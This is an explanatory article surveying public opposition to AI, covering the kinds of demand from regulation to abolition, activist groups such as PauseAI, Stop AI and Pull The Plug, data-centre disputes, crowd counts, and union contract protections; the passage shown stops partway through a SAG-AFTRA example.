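# Public opposition to AI: the range of positions from regulation to abolition

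## The range of demands, from rules to abolition

Opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) is organised or individual effort to limit, stop or reject some or all AI. Trade unions, artists, people who live near data centres, religious leaders, researchers who fear a catastrophe and radical critics of technology take part, but they want different things. Screenwriters have gone on strike for a contract clause. Towns have voted to keep data centres off their land. Some safety campaigners want governments to halt the training of the most capable systems, and a few writers want AI gone altogether. Commentators often call all of these opponents "anti-AI", a label most of them reject.

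Opposition to AI varies widely even within a single survey. *AI resistance* (2025), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, summarises a report in which Can Şimşek and Ayse Gizem Yasar found resistance in the creative industries, border control, medicine, higher education, defence and environmental activism. People's reasons ranged from lost work and biased decisions to faulty diagnoses, mass manipulation and carbon emissions. According to the article, they object less to the technology itself than to how companies and governments build it and hold power through it. That is true of most groups, but not of those who want AI abolished.

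### What opponents mean by "AI"

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "artificial intelligence", which has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, as the linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. People now use it for software that predicts the shapes of proteins, plays chess, translates, transcribes speech, recommends products, matches photographs of faces and produces text and pictures. Bender adds that these are all separate, purpose-built systems, but the general-purpose models of 2026 translate, write code and read images within one system. Still, a protein model and a face-matching camera have very little in common that a law could usefully address, and someone who objects to the camera may not object to the protein model.

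Opponents mostly target five things, including generative AI and advanced AI. Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code after training on large collections of human work. Writers, artists and performers object that it learns from their work and then competes with them. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, so the systems it covers change every few months. Its opponents worry more often about misuse, accidents and loss of control. A single chatbot can belong to both groups, which is one reason people misunderstand each other.

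Surveillance and scoring systems identify faces in a crowd or estimate how much risk a migrant or benefit claimant poses. Critics object to unfair treatment and to being watched at all, and greater accuracy makes the second problem worse. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human abilities in nearly all domains. Nobody has built it yet by most definitions, but laws and campaigns define it differently, which greatly affects what a ban would cover.

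### Four questions that place a demand

Almost any demand can be classified by which AI it covers, which activity it would restrict, how long the restriction would last, and who decides when it ends.

A demand can define the AI it covers by purpose (weapons), by ability (superintelligence) or by the resources used to build it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, leaned towards resources in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested a threshold for the total computation in a training run, arguing that most researchers considered computation a good proxy for a system's power. Computation is fairly easy to measure, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less of it.

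Demands may apply to training a model, releasing it, using it, or building the data centres that run it. A city that forbids its police to use facial recognition leaves companies free to develop the software and sell it elsewhere. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal with more than 200 prominent signatories, similarly distinguishes limits on what AI systems can do from limits on how people and organisations may use them. The first kind falls mainly on developers, and the second on whoever deploys the system.

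How long a halt lasts and who can end it matter most when supporters describe it as temporary. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York suspended state environmental permits for new data centres that consume, or can consume, 50 megawatts or more, as the law firm Linklaters explained in *New York becomes first U.S. state* (2026). The halt ends when the state finishes its new standards or after one year, whichever comes first, Quartz (2026) reported. Four months earlier Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national halt with no time limit. It would last until Congress passes protective laws, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, an article on the senator's website.

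These answers make the common terms fairly exact. A rule, such as a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine, sets conditions on an activity but lets it continue. A licence is permission that someone must get before acting, and the word has two uses in this debate. Copyright licensing means an AI company gets permission from rights holders, usually for payment, to train on their work. Developer licensing means a company must get government approval before it trains or releases a model. A moratorium, or pause, is a halt that ends on a set date or when stated conditions are met. A ban is a legal prohibition on a named system, use or activity, with no end point unless one is specified. Abolition is the demand to end AI as a whole, including systems already in use.

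Refusal is a decision by a person, profession or institution not to use or build AI, and it needs no law. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes non-development, where an organisation chooses not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, where it stops building or using one. The paper draws on a literature review and on real cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. Many of the motives it found were unrelated to ethics, such as poor data, high cost and weak performance. A cancelled AI project is therefore not, by itself, good evidence that anyone opposed it.

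People in the debate do not use these terms consistently. Quartz called New York's order a ban and the law firm Linklaters called it a moratorium, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) cautions that it is not a blanket moratorium. There is more confusion over the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described this as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Another, writing for the technology site Stuff, called it a global ban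 and contrasted it with a temporary pause. By the definitions above, it is a moratorium because it has stated conditions for ending, though a demanding one because the statement does not say who would certify the consensus or how the buy-in would be measured.

### Six demands compared

The table below applies the four questions to six demands. The contract clause is the kind that the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, won in 2023, and the data-centre moratorium is New York's. The pause is the one that signatories requested in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The permanent ban is the one in the bill that Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, summarised in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. Abolition comes from Weinberg's June 2026 essay *AI: The Case for Abolition*, which calls for the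 total elimination of AI and takes the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons as a model.

| Demand | Kind | Which AI | Which activity | For how long | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union contract clause | Rule | Generative AI in scriptwriting | Use by studios | Until the contract expires | Union and studios, in the next negotiation |
| Copyright licence | Licence | Generative AI that learns from the licensed works | Training | The term of the licence | Rights holder and AI company |
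| Data-centre moratorium | Moratorium | None by name; any new data centre of 50 megawatts or more | Construction | One year at most | The state, by finishing its standards |
| Pause on advanced AI | Moratorium | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training | At least six months | Nobody named |
| Permanent superintelligence ban | Ban | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity | Development and deployment | No end | Nobody, unless Congress repeals the law |
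| Total abolition | Abolition | All AI | Every activity | No end | Nobody |

The severity of each demand depends on whom it affects, so the rows don't work well as a scale from mild to severe. An office worker who uses a chatbot would notice no change on the day a superintelligence ban took effect if it covered only systems that nobody has built, but a strict workplace rule could change that worker's job immediately. The effect on companies is roughly the reverse. A contract clause costs a studio some savings, while the ban would block a goal that several leading AI developers have openly set. New York's one-year halt leaves existing data centres running but heavily affects anyone waiting to build. Linklaters put the requests in the state's grid queue at nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026.

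The severity of the permanent ban would depend on how it defines superintelligence. The 2025 statement describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar's definition is much broader, and a regulator might decide that it covers some models already on sale, in which case the ban would remove products that people use every day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a model named Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with roughly human breadth.

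One bill can also contain several kinds of demand. The bill from Sanders and Casar combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a moratorium and a developer licence. It would pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval for deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Someone could easily support the licence but oppose the ban.

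### From killer robots to data centres

Organised opposition to AI is recent, although histories of resistance to machinery usually go back to the Luddites, the English textile workers of the 1810s. One of the first large campaigns was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in April 2013 to seek a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. Governments have discussed the subject ever since. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a binding agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute.

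Local governments acted faster, but on a narrower issue. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, and Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed within months. These laws applied to public agencies but not to private companies. Both the city bans and the weapons campaign targeted particular uses of AI rather than AI research in general.

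The demand to halt development itself reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and liability for harm. They said they did not want to pause AI development in general, and the institute's FAQs said that products already on the market could stay there.

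The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, although pranksters added some false names in the first days. Some people feared that other countries would catch up during a pause, but the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is loose because the biologists were setting limits on work in their own young field, whereas in 2023 direct competitors would have had to stop together.

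Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, and other critics thought the letter dwelt on science-fiction dangers and neglected present harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, wanted an indefinite halt instead. The industry-wide pause never happened. The institute had conceded that its wider proposals would take longer than six months, and the letter did not specify who could end the pause. Its threshold, GPT-4, is also out of date, since by late 2026 even cheap commercial models are more capable. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez still quoted the letter's call for a pause, alongside the 2025 statement on superintelligence, in a March 2026 draft of their data-centre bill on the website of Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026).

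Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, the Writers Guild in May and the actors' union in July. Pay was a central issue for both, but the writers also wanted their contract to protect them against studios using AI to write or rewrite scripts, or treating its output as source material. Their strike lasted 148 days, according to HIIG. The settlement limited both practices and let writers use AI themselves if the studio consented. The guild had asked for much less than the letter's signatories. Unlike them, it could stop production until the studios responded, and it won terms it could enforce.

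Opposition broadened in 2025 and 2026. Barely three years after ChatGPT's release, Computer Weekly's *AI enters its grassroots backlash era* described many forms of rebellion but said it was unclear whether they had affected AI's development, adoption or regulation. Disputes over data centres have since provided firmer evidence of an effect, at least on construction in the United States. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local disputes, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, and another 45 worth almost $68 billion in the second, according to Népszava's *Lázadnak a mesterséges intelligencia adatközpontjai ellen* (2026). These totals include delays, so they overstate what residents have stopped for good. In November voters rejected new data centres in 46 of 47 local referenda across about 13 states, the legal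 scholar Aziz Huq wrote in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026). Places that hold such votes tend to have a dispute already, so the result is a poor guide to national opinion.

*Monthly contestation updates*, from The Contentious Politics of AI Network, recorded a victory for artists in Britain campaigning over the use of copyrighted works in AI training. Calls to prohibit superintelligence came mostly from open letters and small protest groups until September 2026, when Sanders called for an outright ban. Axios described him as the first prominent American politician to do so. On data centres, Sanders has an unusual ally in Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Opponents of AI also disagree with one another. Some critics of the industry regard talk of an AI apocalypse as advertising for it, and would rather fight over the harms that people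 already face.

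## The organisations and how they are built

No single organisation leads the opposition to AI. Trade unions bargain for their members, residents oppose particular building sites, and a handful of campaign groups, most of them less than four years old, try to influence national governments. The campaign groups lend each other speakers and sometimes march together, but they are funded separately and argue about money, breaking the law and what governments should do.

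### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a halt to the largest training runs. PauseAI wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general-purpose systems. The letter inspired this demand, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, which the AI policy publication Transformer ran in November 2025. PauseAI's supporters first protested the month it was founded, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, they held protests in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul.

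PauseAI is now a federation, as Joseph Miller, who directs the British chapter, explained in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). An international body, PauseAI Global, gives new national chapters their initial funding and coordinates work across countries. The chapters, including those in Britain, France and Germany, are separate legal entities and have to raise their own money after that. PauseAI US is fully independent and works with the others only informally. PauseAI also has local groups, which the British chapter starts once a city has enough keen volunteers.

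The British chapter mainly shares PauseAI Global's demand for a global pause, under an international agency that would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. Miller wrote that campaigners are often tempted to water down their message, and that having the demand in the group's name makes this harder. Otherwise the chapter picks its own campaigns. It has asked for a law making developers liable for harm, and for a way to report cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways to the government's AI Security Institute. It leaves drafting treaties to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades.

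The chapter is small for a group with so much press coverage. Miller put its total cost at about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid all of it so far but could do so only until the end of June 2026. Miller had not secured any money after that, although the chapter was still organising marches in November. About 20 volunteers gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 turned up fairly reliably when asked. Miller wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and gave the chapter about a 20 per cent chance of finding them before AI transforms society, or 50 per cent if it had ten staff.

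The chapter has some influence in Parliament, though it is easy to overstate. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it let the institute test Gemini 3 Pro, though it might have done so anyway. The chapter also proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate that December. Miller believed that three MPs drew on its notes in their speeches, and one of them later tabled an amendment that the chapter had proposed. According to Miller, two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and a few staff attended a screening in Parliament of a documentary about a Californian AI bill.

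Miller expects advances in AI to bring in most of the group's recruits. In this view, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before starting to worry, and each more capable model gives more people enough. The group therefore puts more effort into preparing protests, training and local groups for people who are already worried than into persuading the public.

Events in September 2026 fitted the theory rather well. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Only Miller and one other person had attended the chapter's first protest, in 2023.

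### Stop AI and the argument over breaking the law

Transformer reported two origins for Stop AI. According to PauseAI, the group came out of an internal dispute in which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to take illegal direct action, and the two founded Stop AI in 2024 after PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. The other origin is an informal "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence) hashtag on social media. Stop AI works from Oakland, California, and wants a ban on developing AGI, whereas PauseAI asks for a halt that could end. Stop AI's members are best known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

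PauseAI and Stop AI need different people. PauseAI tries to win over legislators and newcomers to politics, and Miller described its tone as more measured than that of a typical advocacy group. Arrests would probably put off both audiences. Stop AI can get attention with only a few people who are willing to stand trial, and the trial then gives it another chance to get attention. In November 2025, someone from San Francisco's public defender's office walked on stage at a public event to hand OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a subpoena for the trial of several Stop AI protesters.

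A group that small depends heavily on a few personalities. Late in 2025 Stop AI expelled Kirchner after an alleged assault on another leader, then warned the police and OpenAI that he might be dangerous. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since the group's founding, and restated its commitment to nonviolence and the law. But PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. The two groups have different rules, which outsiders who lump them together miss, but the people involved did know each other.

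Stop AI is also hostile to people whom outsiders might take for its allies. In February 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference of effective altruists and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it provides much of the funding for AI safety work. Shah chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the AI company Anthropic. Two months later a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter. The group has even criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has himself called for an indefinite halt.

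PauseAI and ControlAI, a lobbying group, make politer versions of the complaint, which is broadly that the established organisations have stayed too close to the AI companies and said too little about stopping them. Holly Elmore, a former animal-welfare activist who leads PauseAI US, came from effective altruism and has become increasingly critical of it. ControlAI devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main funder of AI safety work. Transformer, which reported on the quarrel, is an interested party because Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as it disclosed.

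The established organisations also have reasons to be cautious. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, but soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once called burning down AI laboratories the proper reaction to the risks. An organisation that wants researchers, companies and officials to keep talking to it can't easily employ someone who has said this publicly. Sherman later founded his own organisation.

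### Lobbyists and citizens' assemblies

ControlAI began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy. Transformer considers it the most professional of the activist groups. It mainly approaches legislators directly, following a written strategy it calls the direct institutional plan. It also buys advertising, and once flew a blimp over the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023. It holds no demonstrations, and its methods do not need crowds or a large membership. Its most notable achievement, according to Transformer, was a statement on AI's extinction risk signed by British MPs and members of the House of Lords. The weakness of this approach is that politicians can endorse a statement about a danger without committing to vote for any particular law.

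Pull The Plug, by contrast, began as a popular movement. Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor. Its central demand is for legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* (2026). A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Governments are normally free to ignore these recommendations, but they would have to follow the decisions of a binding assembly.

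The demand specifies who should decide about AI, but not which systems or activities to restrict, or for how long. An assembly could vote for a pause, for mild rules or for more data centres. Pull The Plug has its own views, though, and its *Let People Control AI* accuses the industry of copyright theft, mass misinformation, invasions of privacy and damage to the environment, and argues that women, racialised people and trans people are most affected. Climate and economic campaigners have asked for similar assemblies for years, usually with little success. Transformer expected this campaign to struggle too, because Britain and the United States lacked even basic AI regulation.

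The group relies on meetings and donations for its day-to-day work. Its London members held a placard-making evening before the December march, with food and materials provided. Supporters could book buses to the march and pay what they could afford. The group also planned a public assembly at the end of that day to discuss the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

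Pull The Plug's members sometimes disrupt events as well. In September 2026 one of them stopped a panel at a London event about AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*. She told the speakers that people feared droughts caused by data centres and a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years. PauseAI campaigns on the second fear, but Pull The Plug began by opposing harms AI already causes. Its members therefore seem to be adopting the safety campaigners' arguments.

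### Residents against data centres

Local groups have narrower aims than any of these organisations and have so far had more success. A resident can oppose a data centre because of its water use, its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any opinion about chatbots. Projects are often decided by a council, a permit office or a local ballot, where a few hundred determined people have much more influence than in a national campaign. This helps explain why opponents blocked or delayed dozens of American projects in a single quarter of 2026, while no government has adopted the global pause that PauseAI wants.

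Such groups can also disappear once a developer withdraws, which makes them hard to count or turn into a national force. That may be changing. According to Transformer's guide, Data Center Watch found a "sharp escalation" in activism and increasing coordination among local activists in the second quarter of 2025. In Britain, the environmental group Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centres over one weekend in February 2026. It also supported a march against AI companies in London that Saturday, where many marchers talked about data centres and water.

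### Alliances between camps

That march, on 28 February 2026, brought together two camps that had long opposed each other. Safety campaigners worry mainly about future systems that people might lose control of, while ethics campaigners worry mainly about harm that AI already does. PauseAI UK and Pull The Plug, one from each camp, organised the march with other grassroots groups. It went from OpenAI's London office past those of Google and Meta. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that groups with very different concerns had reached the same conclusion: "slow down". Lurken thought that both camps had good points and that neither needed to win the argument.

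The organisers kept the coalition together partly by combining their demands. They asked the British government to back both binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). PauseAI's press release (2026) put a different request first, that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. The marchers' views varied even more. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies copy artists' work, a musician wanted the authorities to permit only legitimate uses of AI, and a computing graduate feared extinction but doubted that existing models were close to being able to cause it.

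By the winter the two groups were leading separate marches. PauseAI walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November, and two weeks later Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion took the same route. The groups hadn't necessarily fallen out, since Pull The Plug invited every organisation with concerns about AI. But the second march was more political. Its sign-up form, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, let people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. PauseAI UK, by contrast, tries to stay strictly non-partisan by keeping to one issue and using politically neutral language.

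Those blocs are unlikely to attract many conservatives, who have their own organisation, Humans First, which spun out of the Center for AI Safety. The left and right have mostly shared positions without forming a common organisation. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon can both oppose new data centres without sharing a platform on anything else. Similarly, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence.

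An even odder coalition formed in November 2026 around a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In it, the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories should not all be counted as opponents of AI, because people can agree about one company's conduct while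 wanting opposite things from the law.

### Counting the marchers

The marches of 2026 were the largest yet to focus on AI, though other causes have drawn far larger crowds in London. Reports of their size vary. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put the February march at thousands, while the organisers spoke of hundreds. For the 21 November march, Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds, and *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reports nearly a thousand. Mills (2026) gives a count for the London march on 5 December in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. PauseAI's Swedish chapter demonstrated on a Stockholm square at about the same time, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade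 i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

| March or rally | Organisers | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | About 300 at the peak (Transformer) | Thousands (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| London, 21 November | PauseAI | Hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) | Nearly 1,000 (CiudadCCS) |
| London, 5 December | Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds (Mills) | None |
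| Stockholm, reported 5 December | PauseAI Sweden | Several hundred (Techkoll) | None |

Much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things. Miller's figure of 300 for February was the most people present at one time, while Pull The Plug's 500 covered everyone who took part during the day, including in the discussion afterwards. Both figures are plausible, though Miller called the 300 highly uncertain because people came and went and nobody could see the whole crowd at once. Claims of "thousands" are hard to reconcile with either.

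The two November counts, hundreds and nearly a thousand, could both be right. Mills also gives around 1,000 for that day when discussing what PauseAI described as its largest rally, so the number may have come from the organisers. The December figure is the weakest. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, describes the same march and its giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg but gives no number. Crowds outside London can still be tiny, and a San Francisco rally in September 2026 reportedly drew about two dozen people.

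Turnout is most useful for judging whether one organiser is growing. Miller wrote early in 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 people who marched in February would become about 700 by 21 November. The published counts are too imprecise to show whether turnout kept up with this trend, since they are consistent with both 500 and 1,000 people. The February figure is also an unreliable baseline, because around half of those marchers came with Pull The Plug.

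Miller also hopes for a march of a million people after some future AI disaster. A commenter calculated that the seven-month doubling would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd a hundredfold. Miller agreed that the doubling time was not precise, but maintained that the protests were growing at an increasing rate.

Crowd size indicates much less about what the public thinks. In Miller's experience, attendance at the chapter's protests has always depended strongly on how much work went into organising them, and one in February 2025 was small because he was busy that month. Turnout may therefore reflect how much energy the organiser had or how good the mailing list was. Marching also takes far more commitment than agreeing with the cause. If the "tens of thousands" who joined PauseAI UK's campaign in September numbered at least 20,000,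 a crowd of 1,000 two months later could have included at most a twentieth of them.

Crowd size is not a reliable guide to influence. ControlAI collected its signatures from MPs and Lords without holding any demonstrations, and American residents have stopped data centres in towns where a few hundred votes can decide the outcome.

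## Labour protection

A trade union can influence how a company uses AI without organising a large march, because the company already has to negotiate with it over pay and working conditions. Most American unions would rather bargain over AI than keep it out of the workplace. They accept that it may make people more productive and some jobs safer, but they want workers to help decide how employers introduce it and to share in the gains.

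The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions with nearly 15 million workers, set out this case in October 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers*. It argues that earlier waves of globalisation and automation enriched companies and investors in the short term while working families bore the cost. It also argues that people who do a job every day know what it needs better than a distant engineer does, so tools designed without workers' input often work badly. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, said workers are not anti-technology but "anti-greed", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*.

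Workers can share the gains from AI through shorter hours as well as higher pay. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reported that Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has pressed for a 32-hour week. If AI lets a team finish its work in four days, an employer without a union decides alone whether to cut hours or jobs.

### The "Workers First" principles

The AFL-CIO's Workers First Initiative on AI has eight principles. The first is stronger bargaining rights. Employers would negotiate with workers over new technology and, if jobs disappeared, provide advance notice, income support and retraining. The federation also wants safeguards against harmful uses at work, including consent before employers collect data, human review of automated decisions, and a right to appeal decisions about pay, schedules, discipline, hiring and firing. Its transparency principle would let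 workers overrule an AI system on professional grounds without punishment, and would make companies liable for harm.

The other five principles extend beyond the individual workplace. Developers would need creative workers' consent to train AI on their work and would have to pay them for it. Unions would help run training programmes for workers and take part in publicly funded AI research, and public agencies would negotiate with their staff before adopting AI tools. The last principle would prohibit discriminatory systems and punish people who use AI to undermine elections. Almost all of these demands are for rules rather than bans.

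Lauren McFerran, who heads the federation's Technology Institute, says in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* that the institute backs four bills in Congress. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and firing, and the Stop Spying Bosses Act would make them disclose how they monitor staff. The No Fakes Act would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness. The AI Civil Rights Act targets algorithms that discriminate. McFerran called federal progress so far "baby steps".

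Unions have therefore also turned to the states, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025) described. Their record there is mixed. Illinois passed a law against using AI as the sole source of instruction in a college course. In California, the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, twice got the legislature to pass a bill requiring a human driver aboard self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it both times, and Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill, according to Mills Rodrigo's *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (2025).

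In May 2026 the AFL-CIO published a poll of workers conducted with David Binder Research. According to its press release, reprinted in The Stand's *Polling shows massive support for workers-first AI protections* (2026), 94 per cent thought workers should know if AI was monitoring them, but only 7 per cent of those in work said their employer had disclosed how or when it did this. The second figure is hard to interpret because some of the other employers may not use AI monitoring. Shuler put the sample at more than 1,200 and reported that 95 per cent opposed using AI to hire, fire or set pay. The AFL-CIO campaigns for these protections, and its release doesn't give the question wording. The margins are wide enough that a neutral pollster would probably also find majorities, though perhaps smaller ones.

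### What unions put in contracts

**Advance notice** gives a union time to react before a tool is in use. The union contract at the news company Politico requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before management introduces certain new technology, Press Gazette reported. Under a weaker arrangement, Brown University has to notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them, but it doesn't have to reach an agreement.

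**Human review** is meant to leave the decision about whether someone keeps a job to a person, who can hear an explanation and take responsibility. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), which has nearly 310,000 members in Ontario, wants contracts to ban decisions about employees made entirely by AI. Its bargaining guide goes further and recommends keeping AI out of discipline and dismissal altogether, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). These are still demands. Politico's contract requires human oversight of AI in journalism, but not in the company's decisions about its staff.

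**Limits on monitoring** respond to practices that Steffens described to a US House committee. Employers scan emails for signs of union organising, and one school bus driver said that managers watched drivers through cameras installed to protect children. CUPE wants to bar employers from collecting biometric data or using tools that recognise faces or emotions. Hollywood's 2026 actors' contract has a narrower clause, which lets studios collect fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans but use them only for the production or for security, such as opening a door on set.

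**Consent for digital copies** is also a contract issue outside Hollywood. Librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan have a contract that bars their employer from reproducing an employee's voice or likeness with AI without written consent. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) quotes this clause and several others from universities in its *AFT AI Toolkit* (2026). Actors have added detailed payment rules, because a digital copy of an actor can do the work that the actor sells.

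**Retraining** is part of a 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care company, and unions representing 62,000 of its workers. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* describes the agreement as giving workers a say at every stage, from identifying problems to designing tools and training staff. Researchers who studied the negotiations found that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them about it. That supports the unions' claim that bargaining can help a company adopt AI, but it doesn't show whether the agreement will save jobs.

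The most ambitious clauses set **limits on replacement**. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University rules out layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI. This wording leaves some room for evasion, since the university could blame a layoff on its budget or not fill a post when someone retires. Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, won a requirement that AI support them and not replace them. The City University of New York has to put a member of its instructional staff in charge of every course, which protects the job without mentioning AI.

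### A synthetic extra under the 2026 contract

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has some of the most detailed AI terms of any union. Its 2026 film and television contract restricts synthetic performers, AI-generated actors that are not copies of particular real people. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main terms.

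Suppose a studio is filming a restaurant scene for a television drama. It has hired 19 extras and wants to generate a twentieth with AI, a woman eating silently at a back table who looks real but resembles nobody in particular. A human extra would cost at least $231 for an eight-hour day, according to *The 2026 SAG-AFTRA Contract* (Hochfeld, 2026).

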